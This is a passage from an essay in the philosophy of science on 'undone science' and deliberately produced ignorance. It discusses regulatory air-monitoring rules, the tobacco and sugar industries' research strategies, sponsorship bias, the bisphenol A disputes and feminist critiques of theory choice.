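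The cuts may also make the resulting gap harder to measure. The plaintiffs in the NIH case allege that the agency now screens grants and applications for 235 terms, including "gender", "equity" and "climate change". One plaintiff, the surgeon Arghavan Salles, has studied gender equity and sexual harassment for over fifteen years. She says she had to describe this work in a January 2026 application without the words "gender", "equity" or "sexual". If many researchers do the same, anyone who counts grants by keyword will overestimate how much research has disappeared. But some researchers are changing their subject. Harvard Chan School's *High court OKs pause of $800 million in NIH grants* quotes one who now plans to work on mental health more broadly, in a climate "where equity is not a focus". An investigator would have to read the projects themselves to see whether the research has changed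 or only its description.

### Rules about what counts as data

A regulator's choice of what to measure can keep a question from being studied even if nobody opposes the research. Gwen Ottinger describes an example in her study of air monitoring, one of four studies that Frickel and colleagues brought together. Ottinger, who has a background in engineering, volunteered for two environmental groups in California and Louisiana between 2001 and 2003 and interviewed more than fifty people, including activists, regulators and company representatives.

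Residents near refineries and chemical plants suspected that emissions were making them ill. With help from activists, they sampled the air using "buckets", cheap devices that collect air for a few minutes and so can catch the pollution from a flare or an accident. Regulators and companies used steel canisters. To get a broad picture of air quality, regulators filled a canister over twenty-four hours, every sixth day.

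Suppose a flare raises the level of benzene, a toxic chemical, to fifty times normal for half an hour. On a sampling day, the 24-hour average would be only about twice normal. On average, five out of six such flares will happen on days when nobody takes a sample. The regulator could collect data this way for years and never measure a peak.

The cause was probably the way the rules define a safe level, not the equipment. Canisters can take short samples too, and laboratories analysed the contents of buckets and canisters by the same federal method. But Louisiana's limits for these chemicals were averages over eight hours or a year, so a reading from a few minutes could not show that anyone had exceeded them. In 2001 activists announced that a sample taken near a refinery in New Sarpy contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene. Jim Hazlett, an official in the state's environmental department,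 told Ottinger that such claims were "not true".

Hazlett was right that an air sample taken over a few minutes cannot be compared with a limit on long-term averages. But he did not address the residents' question of whether the peaks were harming them.

The rules also helped the activists. An EPA laboratory had tested the quality of the bucket results, so activists could answer the charge that the bucket had contaminated the samples. After residents of Norco, another Louisiana town, recorded high concentrations, Shell Chemical began an extensive monitoring programme there in 2002. The programme produced rare data on the air beside a plant, but it too was designed around long-term averages.

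To find out whether a rule is responsible for a gap in the evidence, an investigator can read the protocol and identify results it could never record. The investigator can then check whether an available method could record them and whether the authorities would accept that method. In Louisiana, such a method existed but the authorities did not accept it, so the rule is a plausible cause of the gap.

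Comparing states would provide stronger evidence, since only Louisiana and North Carolina had state limits for these chemicals at the time. If scientists in other states studied the health effects of peaks just as rarely, the limits cannot be the whole explanation, and habit or cost may matter more. Ottinger's work for the activists may have made her more sympathetic to them, but her main point about averages rests on published standards that anyone could check.

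Even testing meant to inform the public can leave gaps of this kind. Frickel and colleagues, citing earlier work by Scott Frickel and M. B. Vincent, describe "regulatory knowledge gaps" as an unintended consequence of the EPA's testing in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina.

### Supporters who leave the agenda to scientists

Unlike the residents near the refineries, who pressed their question, supporters of the British breast cancer charity mostly left such questions to scientists. Gibbon explains this largely by history. British cancer research has long depended on private donations, first from philanthropists and later from public fundraising. Charities presented the work as a war in which the public would provide the money and scientists would win by finding a cure.

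The women Gibbon interviewed described their own part in similar terms. One had read about a £1,000 fundraising challenge during chemotherapy and wanted to "put something back". She later offered to help with proofreading and leaflets, and said the work had given her a new life. Another told Gibbon, "I don't think laypeople can make a significant contribution to what we should study." Many, including some who saw themselves more as advocates than as fundraisers, thought that training more patients to influence research might threaten its quality.

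This suggests that the women deferred out of considered judgment and not just shyness. Their deference also affected the research agenda, because their fundraising was closely tied to basic research in genetics, while environmental causes of the disease continued to get little attention.

It is harder to show that loyalty caused the neglect of environmental causes. Gibbon's interviews cannot show whether other research would have been done if the same women had demanded it, since the charity's scientists might have refused or had no promising study to offer. The charity's records might show whether supporters ever proposed such research and how the charity replied. An investigator could also compare the charity with others that give patients a vote on grants. If those charities fund much the same research, loyalty explains little of the neglect.

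### Topics that researchers avoid

Scientists who drop an idea before mentioning it to anyone leave no record of the decision, whereas a funder's refusal is usually documented. To learn about such decisions, Joanna Kempner and two colleagues conducted ten pilot interviews and then, in 2002 and 2003, interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious US universities by telephone. The researchers worked in fields including neuroscience, microbiology, sociology, industrial psychology, and drug and alcohol research. The interviews were about "forbidden knowledge", meaning work that scientists decide not to produce because they consider it taboo, too contentious or politically sensitive.

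Some limits on research are formal and public. The Nuremberg Code restricts experiments on human beings, and in 1975 scientists meeting at Asilomar in California called for a moratorium on certain kinds of genetic engineering. The people Kempner interviewed more often described unwritten limits. They knew the limits in their own fields well, usually because somebody had attacked their work or a colleague's. Accounts of these attacks then circulated as warnings to others.

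Researchers who worked with animals described colleagues receiving threatening letters and razor blades in envelopes. One said he would use only animals such as mice and fruit flies, not primates, because "I would like to lunatic-proof my life as much as possible." Another refused to speak until the interviewer proved which institution she came from, in case she was gathering information for an animal rights group.

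Opponents could have this effect without threatening anyone. Some alcohol researchers wanted to run trials of controlled drinking, in which alcoholics learn to drink in moderation. They told the interviewers that Alcoholics Anonymous had so successfully defined treatment as lifelong abstinence that much of the public considered any other goal taboo. Several researchers also avoided studying the health benefits of giving out clean needles or free condoms because they expected opposition from local groups.

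Kempner and her colleagues chose the fields to capture the range of such experiences, not to measure how common they are. The finding that unwritten limits came up more often than formal ones therefore describes only these 41 people, and doesn't show how much research American scientists abandon out of fear. Estimating that would take an anonymous survey asking a random sample of scientists which specific projects they had dropped and why.

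The interviews also depend on people's accounts of their own motives. A scientist who blames activists for the lack of a controlled-drinking trial might have failed to get funding for it anyway. One check would be to compare a specialty that experienced a well-known attack with a similar one that did not. If only researchers in the first specialty then switched to other animals or topics, fear would be a likely explanation. Another check would be to look at countries where the subject is less controversial. If scientists there had completed the same trials, neither the method nor a lack of scientific interest could explain why nobody had run them in the United States.

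Campaigners cause undone science in Kempner's study and expose it in Ottinger's, and the same organisation can do both. Greenpeace, for example, wanted chemists to stop developing most uses of chlorine and start developing alternatives. An animal rights group may begin by opposing some experiments and end up supporting more humane ones. Other groups have called for moratoria on research into nuclear energy, genetically modified food and nanotechnology. An investigator who relies on campaigners to identify gaps should therefore also ask what research those campaigners have discouraged.

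Frickel and colleagues are ambivalent about this power. It can give a voice to people whom the system usually excludes, but they are troubled that researchers may drop a topic out of fear, without any public discussion. It also matters how a group exerts its influence. In 1985, after pressure from animal rights organisations, Congress passed a law requiring federally funded institutions to have committees on the care and use of animals. Scientists could argue against that law in public and can still appeal to its wording. They have no comparable way to contest a razor blade sent in an envelope, and a colleague who changes course because of one may never tell anyone why.

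## How to recognise ignorance that was produced on purpose

The activists who sent threats to animal researchers wanted certain experiments to stop. From the 1950s onwards, American cigarette companies instead called for more research and paid for a great deal of it, while working to keep open the question of whether smoking causes disease. Their campaign is Proctor's chief example of ignorance as a strategic ploy, and the companies' own papers document it unusually well.

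### The tobacco campaign

In 1953 Ernest Wynder and his colleagues at the Sloan-Kettering Institute reported that tobacco tar painted on the skin of mice caused fatal cancers. Fernández Pinto writes in *To Know or Better Not to* that on 15 December the presidents of four tobacco companies met John Hill, the head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The industry founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, and announced it in 1954 with full-page advertisements in 448 newspapers. The companies promised to support research on smoking and health, and stressed that nobody had proved cigarettes harmful. More than half of the committee's first-year budget went to Hill & Knowlton.

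As Proctor recounts in Proctor and Schiebinger, the tobacco industry found a reason to reject each kind of evidence. It dismissed epidemiology, the study of patterns of disease in populations, as "mere statistics", and autopsy findings as anecdotes. It said the matter would be settled by laboratory experiments, knowing how hard that would be. Lung cancer takes twenty or thirty years or more to develop in smokers, and rats don't live that long. When researchers did produce cancer in mice with tar, the industry admitted only that smoke contained "mouse carcinogens". Only an experiment that deliberately exposed people to a suspected cause of cancer could have met its standard.

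The committee and its successor spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research, very little of it related to smoking. Most of the money went to basic biochemistry, and other grants supported work on heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones and nervous tension. The first scientific director, the geneticist Clarence Cook Little, favoured the idea that cancer has genetic origins. Scientists sat on an advisory board, but Fernández Pinto notes that lawyers screened the applications first, with future lawsuits in mind.

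In 1958 the industry set up a separate lobbying body, the Tobacco Institute. Its monthly newsletter, *Tobacco and Health Report*, went to hundreds of thousands of physicians and thousands of people in government, industry and journalism. Articles from 1963 and 1964 had titles such as "Rare Fungus Infection Mimics Lung Cancer" and "Lung Cancer Rare in Bald Men". The newsletter suggested viruses, air pollution, genes and the mites in bird feathers as causes of lung cancer, but never tobacco.

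In 1966, two years after the US Surgeon General's report on smoking, a Harris poll found that fewer than half of American adults considered smoking a "major" cause of lung cancer. The poll cannot show how much of this the industry caused, since smokers had their own reasons to doubt the finding.

The research later helped the companies in court. When smokers sued, the companies argued that everyone had always known cigarettes were dangerous, so smokers were to blame. They also argued that nobody had proved the danger, so they were not at fault for failing to warn of it. Proctor calls the work they had funded "alibi research" because it served this defence. The companies also hired historians to testify about what people had known and when. By 2005, at least 36 academic historians had testified for the industry and three against it.

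Proctor was one of the three, so he writes as an opponent of the industry. But his main claims about its intentions rest on the industry's own documents, tens of millions of which went online after a legal settlement in 1998. A 1969 internal memo at the manufacturer Brown & Williamson contained the line "doubt is our product". A few years later a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute described the aim as creating "doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". In the 1980s Philip Morris made it a strategic objective to maintain scientific doubt about second-hand smoke.

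### Why sound research can still mislead

Proctor calls the kind of work the committee supported "decoy research". A company or trade group funds it to draw attention away from a harm while appearing to study that harm. The scientists can be honest and their results correct, because the misleading impression comes from what the sponsor chose to fund and how it described the whole programme.

Suppose an industry council pays for 100 studies related to cancer. Ninety-five are about how cells grow, and five compare smokers with non-smokers. The council can later say truthfully that 95 of its 100 studies found no evidence against cigarettes. But those 95 would have had the same results whether or not smoking causes cancer. Only the other five are relevant, and if all five found more cancer among smokers, the relevant evidence consistently links smoking to cancer.

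Research on other causes misleads in a different way. A disease can have several causes, so a real link between lung cancer and keeping birds would not by itself show that cigarettes don't cause the disease. It would weaken the evidence against cigarettes only if smokers kept birds more often than other people and this explained their higher rate of cancer. A physician who skimmed the industry's newsletter could easily mistake a list of additional causes for rival explanations.

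The companies also exploited real gaps in knowledge. Nobody in the 1950s understood how smoke turns a healthy cell into a cancerous one, and biochemists had good reasons to investigate. Proctor cites the epidemiologist Richard Peto, who pointed out that nobody needed to know the biochemistry of cancer to realise that cigarettes were causing it. The industry presented the mechanism as something scientists had to understand before they could say whether smoking caused cancer.

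Checking each paper for errors would therefore not expose a decoy. An investigator has to go through the whole list of grants and count how many of the funded studies could have detected the harm.

### Sugar, teeth and hearts

Internal documents show that the sugar industry tried to influence a public research agenda. Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt (2015), in *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, examined 319 industry documents from 1959 to 1971. The industry could not credibly deny that sugar contributes to tooth decay, so it promoted ways to reduce the damage without people eating less sugar. It funded research on enzymes to break up dental plaque and on a vaccine against decay. In 1971 the federal dental institute launched a research programme on tooth decay, and its first call for proposals incorporated 78% of what the industry had submitted. The programme's initial priorities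 left out research that could have harmed the industry.

The overlap alone would be weak evidence of influence, since a dentist with no ties to the industry might also have wanted a vaccine. The documents strengthen the case because they record why the industry wanted this research and how it cultivated the institute's leaders.

In a better-known case, the same three researchers reported in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016) that a trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, had secretly paid for a review article published in a leading medical journal in 1967. The foundation set the review's objective, contributed articles and saw drafts. The review identified fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence about sugar.

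In *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (2023), the philosopher Inmaculada de Melo-Martín uses this case to show that a company can promote ignorance by encouraging agreement as well as doubt. She adds that the industry's research on fat was arguably sound, even though it drew attention away from sugar. But she notes that the story is disputed. In *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018), David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer argued that historians were reading sinister motives into what was then ordinary industry funding. The documents are good evidence of what the foundation wanted and concealed, but much weaker evidence that the reviewers would otherwise have reached a different conclusion or that nutrition science would have taken a different course.

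### What sponsors do to results and to questions

Scandals like these cannot show how common such influence is, because historians study the companies whose files they can get. Systematic reviews give a broader picture, although most are about medicine.

The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported favourable results for effectiveness 1.27 times as often, and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

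Part of the difference might be innocent, since companies may pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, which choosing promising drugs would not explain. The usual measures of trial quality, such as proper randomisation, did not account for the difference either.

A dispute over the painkiller Vioxx shows how much can depend on interpretation. In a trial that its manufacturer, Merck, began in 1999, patients who took Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack as those who took another painkiller, Aleve. Merck's scientists proposed that Vioxx was harmless and that Aleve protected the heart. For that to explain the whole difference, Aleve would have had to prevent three-quarters of heart attacks. Fernández Pinto notes that this would have made Aleve far more effective than aspirin,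 although nobody had previously shown that Aleve prevented any heart attacks.

Sponsors can also influence where research appears. The tobacco industry, for example, promoted its position on second-hand smoke partly through symposia. A 1994 study by Lisa Bero and colleagues found that 46% of symposium articles on the subject agreed with the industry's position, compared with 20% of articles in peer-reviewed journals. Only 22% of the symposium articles agreed that second-hand smoke was a health risk, compared with 49% of the journal articles. Anyone who counted all these articles equally would have overestimated how much independent scientists disagreed.

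None of these comparisons can detect an effect on which questions scientists ask, because they all begin with completed studies. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) looked for that effect in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, a review of 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics by source of funding and showed that industry tends to favour products and activities that can be sold. These comparisons do not prove that the money changed anyone's topic, since scientists who already work on saleable products are more likely to attract sponsors. Seven other studies used internal documents and found deliberate attempts to steer whole fields towards topics that supported an industry's legal or political position. But companies whose files become public have often been sued, so they may not be typical.

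Sponsorship is a reason to examine both the results and the choice of questions more closely, but it does not prove that anyone meant to deceive. A company that studies only its own products may simply want to sell them.

### Tests for a ploy

Internal documents are the best evidence of intention, and they settled the argument about tobacco. But they usually become public only after a whistleblower or a court intervenes. De Melo-Martín points out that the tobacco, oil and drug companies' motives became known long after most of the damage was done. It is also unclear whose motives should count when executives, lawyers and hundreds of scientists all contribute to a programme. And bad motives do not make a result false. *What Exactly is Presupposed by Agnotology* defends the role of intentions in reply, arguing that a theory of deliberately produced ignorance would be seriously incomplete without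 them. Both positions seem right, because defining a ploy may require reference to intentions even if investigators have to rely on other signs to identify one.

One such sign is a mismatch between the question a research programme advertises and the questions it studies. When the tobacco committee announced its first grants in 1954, the surgeon Alton Ochsner noticed that they left out the critical subjects, such as how to make smoking less likely to cause lung cancer. He wrote that these areas had apparently "been declared out of bounds". He spotted the problem using only the committee's public promise and its list of grants, decades before the internal documents came out. He could not tell from the mismatch who had caused it or why, but it would have justified asking the committee to explain its choices.

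The philosopher Martin Carrier proposes a related test for individual studies in a chapter of Kourany and Carrier (2020), *Science and the Production of Ignorance*. He calls it "false advertising" when a study's design supports one conclusion but the researchers draw or suggest another without acknowledging the difference. Anyone can check a published paper for this without guessing at motives.

Carrier's main example is bisphenol A, a chemical in many plastics that resembles the hormone oestrogen. Industry-funded researchers tested it on a strain of rat that, according to critics, responds only weakly to oestrogen. Although illness in such rats would be strong evidence of danger, their staying healthy would be only weak evidence of safety, because the chemical might still harm more sensitive animals. Yet a study sponsored by the American Plastics Council concluded that low doses should not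 be expected to affect people.

George Gray and colleagues, who conducted that study, replied that they had used a standard commercial strain, whereas a leading critic, Frederick vom Saal, had used rats that he bred himself and that might have become unusually sensitive. Each side accused the other of departing from normal practice. Carrier thinks his test can settle the case anyway, because even if vom Saal's rats were too sensitive, Gray and colleagues still had to show that their own were sensitive enough, and they did not.

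Carrier applies the same standard to a scientist on the other side of a different dispute. In 2012 Gilles-Éric Séralini, a long-standing opponent of genetically modified crops, reported more cancer in rats that had eaten modified maize and small amounts of the weedkiller Roundup. The number and strain of rats would have been acceptable in a study of toxic effects, but a cancer study would normally have needed groups five times as large and a strain less prone to tumours. The journal retracted the paper but found no evidence of fraud. When Séralini and his colleagues republished the work in 2014, they limited their claims to toxic effects and mentioned cancer only in passing.

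This even-handedness is the main appeal of Carrier's test over the one proposed by Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner. They consider dissent harmful if a mistake would have serious consequences, if it breaks an established scientific standard, and if it protects producers from risk at the public's expense. Carrier objects that these criteria would not cover Séralini, whose errors threatened producers, but would cover the officials who feared an epidemic in 2009 and approved swine flu vaccines after reduced testing. Established standards can also be poor. One standard for insect-resistant maize requires testing only the purified insecticidal protein, so scientists who follow it could miss harm caused by the whole plant.

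However, Carrier's test is better at identifying misleading studies than at identifying deliberate attempts to mislead. Carrier treats a discrepancy between a study's conclusions and its data as an indirect sign of intention, but many honest scientists also claim more than their data support.

The test also misses decoy research if investigators apply it one paper at a time. The tobacco committee falsely advertised its programme as a whole, but a biochemist it funded who drew only biochemical conclusions did not advertise anything falsely. Investigators should therefore apply the test to the committee's description of the whole programme.

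### When campaigners and manufacturers both want more research

Cigarette companies said for decades that more research was needed, and campaigners have said the same about pollutants and breast cancer. Delay benefits the manufacturer if a product stays on sale until the research is finished, and it benefits the campaigners if regulators withdraw the product in the meantime. The fact that someone benefits from delay is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

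Which study each side wants is more informative than whether it calls for more research. Suppose a manufacturer and a campaign group both want more research on a solvent that may be making factory workers ill. The manufacturer offers to fund a search for genes that make people susceptible to the illness. The campaigners want to compare workers who handle the solvent with similar workers who don't. The comparison could reveal whether the solvent is harmful, while the search for genes probably could not. If the manufacturer presents the genetic research as its answer to whether the solvent is safe, it is diverting attention from the study that could address that question.

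The campaigners have to pass the same test. If they recruit only workers who already blame the solvent for their symptoms, they will find plenty of illness even if the solvent is harmless. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism had this defect, among others. Carrier reports that the children came from families who already suspected a link, and that Wakefield was then a consultant to a law firm representing such families. He was later found to have manipulated his data, and the General Medical Council barred him from practising medicine in Britain.

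By this standard, the Louisiana residents who wanted measurements of short bursts of pollution had a good case. Continuous monitoring could have shown whether the bursts were frequent and intense or rare and slight.

An investigator can also ask each side in advance what result would change its position, and then check whether that result does change it. The cigarette companies asked for laboratory evidence, but when experiments on mice provided it, they objected that mice were not people. One such retreat proves little. Philosophers of science such as Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to stick with a promising theory despite awkward results. But the companies responded in much the same way to epidemiology, autopsies and animal experiments, and never named a feasible study that would have satisfied them, a pattern that is much harder to explain as scientific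 caution.

### Does agnotology have a standard of its own?

When scholars of agnotology say that the tobacco campaign produced ignorance, they are criticising it as well as describing it. In *Tensions in agnotology* (2015), Fernández Pinto argued that these scholars have unstated normative commitments that are in tension with their descriptive accounts. She concluded that the field still needed a clearly stated way to identify and evaluate what is wrong with privately funded science.

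Deliberately produced ignorance is hard to recognise because the cigarette companies used ordinary scientific practices. Fernández Pinto lists five: emphasising uncertainty, funding research they liked, recruiting eminent scientists, publicising favourable results and criticising unfavourable ones. Most research organisations do all of these. A sceptic could say that the companies only rearranged how knowledge is produced, as people have often done before, and that calling the outcome ignorance merely expresses disapproval.

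Her reply is that the practices came to serve a commercial purpose instead of an epistemic one, while still appearing to aim at knowledge. The change of purpose cannot be enough, since a drug company may run a trial only to make money and still learn whether the drug works. Her point about the false appearance is more convincing, because it identifies a deception. People trusted the tobacco committee's research because they thought it was meant to find out whether smoking was dangerous.

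Carrier's test gives this reply a firmer basis, because a reader can judge that a study cannot support its stated conclusion without deciding whether profit is a worse motive than public health or whether a critic's politics are acceptable. People can also disagree about the standards of evidence the test relies on, as the dispute over the rats shows. But those disagreements are about whether a particular experiment could have detected a particular effect, which further experiments can often settle.

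The lack of an explicit standard matters most when scholars extend the tobacco comparison to new cases. Following the historian of economics Philip Mirowski, Fernández Pinto applies it to the claim that government housing policy caused the 2008 financial crisis. She presents good evidence against the claim, including Federal Reserve figures showing that private lenders issued more than 84% of subprime mortgages in 2006, and describes how think tanks spread it. But people can promote a mistaken theory energetically because they believe it, and she cites no internal document comparable to the tobacco memos. Her evidence that the claim is wrong is stronger than her evidence that anyone meant to produce ignorance.

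### When the accusation is used against legitimate dissent

The tobacco campaign itself included accusations of corrupt science. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking wives of heavy smokers in Japan had a higher risk of lung cancer. The industry accused him of serious statistical errors, although its own researchers had found his results correct. It later helped popularise the phrase "junk science", which its allies used against the EPA's 1992 report on second-hand smoke. Opponents of climate policy likewise accuse climate scientists of serving companies that profit from green subsidies. Almost anyone in a public controversy can point to an opponent's financial or political interests, so an accusation of corrupt science needs evidence about the research itself.

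How much evidence is needed to judge that ignorance was produced on purpose depends on the consequences of that judgement. De Melo-Martín thinks an unreliable test does little harm if it only leads scientists to examine some research more carefully, since examining research is part of their job. She considers it far more dangerous if it leads them to ignore the research, or leads funders and journals to block it. She expects the mistakes to mostly affect marginal groups and people who challenge accepted methods, because scientific communities are not very diverse and tend to be conservative about new approaches.

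People who demand undone science are at particular risk of being mistaken for people trying to manufacture doubt. The philosopher David Harker has suggested that critics may be acting in bad faith when they address the public instead of other scientists, or attack a theory without offering an alternative. Campaigners who want research on a neglected hazard often do both. They go to the newspapers because scientists won't listen, as de Melo-Martín observes of groups without recognised expertise, and they have no developed theory because nobody has done the research.

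Carrier recommends answering one-sided research with studies that approach the question from another side. In the early 2000s, scientists debated whether aspirin gradually loses its power to prevent blood clots. A journalist later found that a company selling a rival drug had started the debate, and that the main aspirin manufacturer had funded some of the scientists on the other side. Carrier thinks the competing interests corrected each other. This can work when two companies want opposite answers and both can afford research, but people who live beside a refinery seldom have a wealthy backer to pay for the study they need.

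## Whether a gap in the evidence weakens what has been concluded

Philosophers such as Ruphy and Dorato can accept that money, rules and fear shape research agendas and still deny that this weakens the conclusions scientists have reached, since a study that nobody carries out has no effect on existing studies.

*How Values in Scientific Discovery and Pursuit Alter Theory Appraisal* argues that a gap in the evidence often weakens the conclusions drawn. How well a theory is doing depends partly on which data researchers have collected and which rival theories they have thought of. Nonepistemic values influence both, so they also influence how good the theory looks.

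Elliott and McKaughan illustrate this with a murder mystery, in which a new hypothesis "can transform what appeared to be irrelevant facts into crucial pieces of evidence". Suppose the police suspect the victim's nephew or gardener. The gardener has an alibi, so the evidence points to the nephew. Nobody pays attention to a torn-up prescription in the wastepaper basket until a detective suggests that the doctor did it. The prescription now matters, and the detective has a reason to look for evidence nobody has collected, such as the doctor's appointment book. The case against the nephew is now weaker, although no fact about him has changed. If the police had overlooked the doctor out of respect for the medical profession, that social attitude would have made the nephew look guiltier.

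### What high doses could not show

For decades toxicologists mostly worked with a threshold model, in which a poison does no harm below a certain dose. They also tested mainly high doses, because the effects of low doses are hard to detect in small groups of animals. If a low dose of some chemical causes a tumour in one extra rat per thousand, the expected number of extra tumours in a group of 50 rats is 0.05, so the experiment will almost certainly miss the effect. A dose that causes tumours in one rat in five will produce about ten in the same group.

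The results of these tests fitted the threshold model. They would have fitted several other models about as well, because the models disagree mainly about low doses, where there were few data.

Later research on low doses weakened the threshold model. Some of it concerned hormesis, in which a substance has opposite effects at low and high doses, so that a poison might be beneficial in small amounts. Elliott and McKaughan point out that industry and the military paid for some of this work. Both could save money if regulators relaxed pollution limits. Their motives are no reason to reject the results, but they help explain why the research was done. The old high-dose experiments were still accurate, but they no longer supported the threshold model as well as they had seemed to.

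Values can also affect the design of an experiment. Elliott and McKaughan cite Frederick vom Saal and Claude Hughes's 2005 review of studies on bisphenol A (BPA), an oestrogen-like chemical used in plastics. In the review, 94 of the 104 government-funded studies found effects at low doses, but none of the 11 industry-funded studies did.

Chance is very unlikely to explain such a split, but the two groups differed in more than funding. Small academic laboratories may find it easier to publish an effect than the absence of one, which would inflate the 94. An effect in a rat's tissue is also not always harmful, and vom Saal was a party to the dispute. Even so, someone who had read only the 11 industry studies would have had good reason to think that nobody had found an effect at low doses. The insensitive strain of rat that Carrier discusses plausibly helps explain why those studies found none.

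In 2012 US government agencies and academic scientists began a joint programme called CLARITY-BPA to settle the matter. A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) laboratory tested five daily doses of BPA on rats, from 2.5 to 25,000 micrograms per kilogram of body weight, and academic teams examined animals and tissue from the same experiment. In 2018 the FDA said its own results supported its view that the authorised uses of BPA were safe. Several academic teams reported effects, some at the lowest dose. Critics objected that the FDA had again chosen rats that respond weakly to oestrogen.

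The two sides still disagreed after sharing the animals, partly because they had different expectations. In one group of animals, the FDA's own scientists found more mammary tumours at the lowest dose but not at higher ones. Anyone who expects harm to increase with dose will suspect a fluke, while those who think hormone-like chemicals can have effects at low doses that they don't have at high doses will want to repeat the experiment.

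In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the daily intake of BPA it considers safe from 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2 nanograms, a 20,000-fold reduction. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed and proposed a limit a thousand times higher than the authority's new one, but still well below the old one. In December 2024 the European Commission adopted a ban on BPA in most materials that touch food, with transition periods for manufacturers.

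The authority had based its earlier limit on changes in the kidneys of mice, and it based the new one on an increase in certain immune cells, also in mice. The kidney data were as good as before. But they justified the old limit only on the assumption that BPA affects nothing more sensitive than the kidney, and nobody could check that assumption until researchers measured the immune cells.

### Choosing the best of a biased set

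The critics in the BPA dispute had a rival hypothesis and wanted it tested, but sometimes nobody has proposed a rival. In *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, Okruhlik (1994) asks what happens if scientists evaluate theories perfectly but all the theories come from people who share a prejudice.

She imagines a series of theories about female behaviour, all proposed by men in a deeply sexist culture. The theories differ in many ways, and scientists compare them fairly and choose the one the evidence supports best. The winner will probably still be sexist, because nobody put forward a theory that wasn't. It will also seem more and more secure as it passes further tests against rivals with the same fault.

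Okruhlik's examples include fertilisation. Biologists long described the egg as passive and the sperm as burrowing in. Researchers using electron microscopes later found that the egg grows tiny projections that clasp the sperm and slowly draw it in. These projections were visible in photographs of sea urchin eggs published in 1895, but scientists largely ignored them. Like the prescription in the wastepaper basket, they seemed unimportant until someone had a theory that gave the egg an active role.

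Scientists can make the same omission when they design an experiment. To find out what keeps order in a troop of rhesus monkeys, the primatologist C. R. Carpenter removed the dominant males. He did no control study removing other members, so if order broke down, he could not tell whether the cause was the loss of dominant males in particular or the loss of any member. Okruhlik, who takes the case from Donna Haraway, observes that no experimenter can control for everything, and that background theory determines which controls seem worthwhile.

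Okruhlik goes further than complaining about careless science. She argues that bias could survive even if nobody reasoned as badly as some nineteenth-century researchers did. These researchers believed that women were less intelligent than men, tried the ratio of brain to body mass as a measure of intelligence, and dropped it when it turned out to favour women. Any defender of the value-free ideal can condemn that.

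A book review, *Biology and Society* (1998), partly agreed with her argument but objected that her examples often involve extreme underdetermination, where the evidence leaves a great many theories open. The objection is fair, and it limits how widely the argument applies. Where data are scarce, as they are about how early humans obtained their food, one new theory can change the whole picture. It is much harder to believe that a theory no one has thought of would overturn the double-helix structure of DNA.

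Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Impact of Theorizing*, finds a different weakness in Okruhlik's argument, which assumes that scientists can only judge a theory to be better than its existing rivals. In fact, they often judge how likely a theory is to be true. Climate scientists, for instance, put the probability that humans have contributed to changes in temperature extremes at 90 to 100%. If they can do this, a defender of the ideal can reply that the evidence for a theory can be assessed on its own, whatever rivals people happen to have invented.

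Dellsén repairs the argument with an episode from physics. In the decade after Einstein published special relativity in 1905, European physicists became much less confident in Hendrik Lorentz's older ether theory, although there were hardly any relevant new observations. They had learned only that another theory could explain what they already knew, and they were right to change their minds. Before 1905, they had thought that any plausible theory needed an absolute frame of reference, and Einstein showed that a plausible theory could do without one.

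If a new theory can rationally lower confidence in an old one, then a failure to develop new theories can leave that confidence higher than it would have been. Values that discourage people from inventing rivals to a theory will therefore protect it, even if everyone evaluates it faultlessly. Dellsén's example is evolutionary explanations of the female orgasm. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd reviewed 21 of them, and all but one treated the orgasm as an adaptation rather than a by-product. Lloyd thinks the evidence does not justify this preference and partly blames the assumption that female sexuality resembles male sexuality.

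Values can also lead people to propose too many rival explanations. In 1959 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that lung cancer might cause smoking, because people with an unnoticed inflammation might smoke more to soothe it. Fisher smoked, disliked government regulation and took a fee from the tobacco industry. A rival explanation should lower confidence in a theory only to the extent that the rival is plausible.

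### Blind spots in research on women's health

Bueter argues in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* that scientists may be unable to tell whether they have all the relevant evidence, because which data are relevant can depend on a theory that nobody has proposed. She is responding to the idea that scientists should have all of it before they accept a theory. She calls her reply the argument from blind spots and first made it in 2015, using women's health research as her case study.

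Until the 1990s, researchers usually tested treatments on men and applied the results to everyone. American guidance from 1977 excluded women of childbearing age from many trials, after several drugs had harmed foetuses. Researchers interpreted it so broadly that they also left out women past the menopause and even female laboratory animals. When physicians learned that heart attacks in women often have different symptoms, they called those symptoms "atypical". They underdiagnosed and undertreated heart attacks in women, and more women died as a result.

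A defender of the value-free ideal could say that this was simply a bad inference, because data about men support conclusions only about men. That is partly right, but every trial leaves some kinds of people out, and physicians need some basis for deciding which differences they can ignore. Nobody refuses to apply a result to people with green eyes because the volunteers all had brown eyes. Since hardly any studies compared the sexes, physicians had little evidence that sex mattered. The assumption that it didn't matter made the inference seem safe, and it also discouraged the research that would have shown the mistake.

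In 1993 Congress required NIH-funded clinical trials to include women and analyze their results separately. Some people dismissed the law as political interference in science. Researchers have since found that many drugs work less well in women, cause them more side effects or require a different dose. This is good evidence for Bueter's diagnosis, because a political demand changed what researchers studied and the new data contradicted what physicians had assumed.

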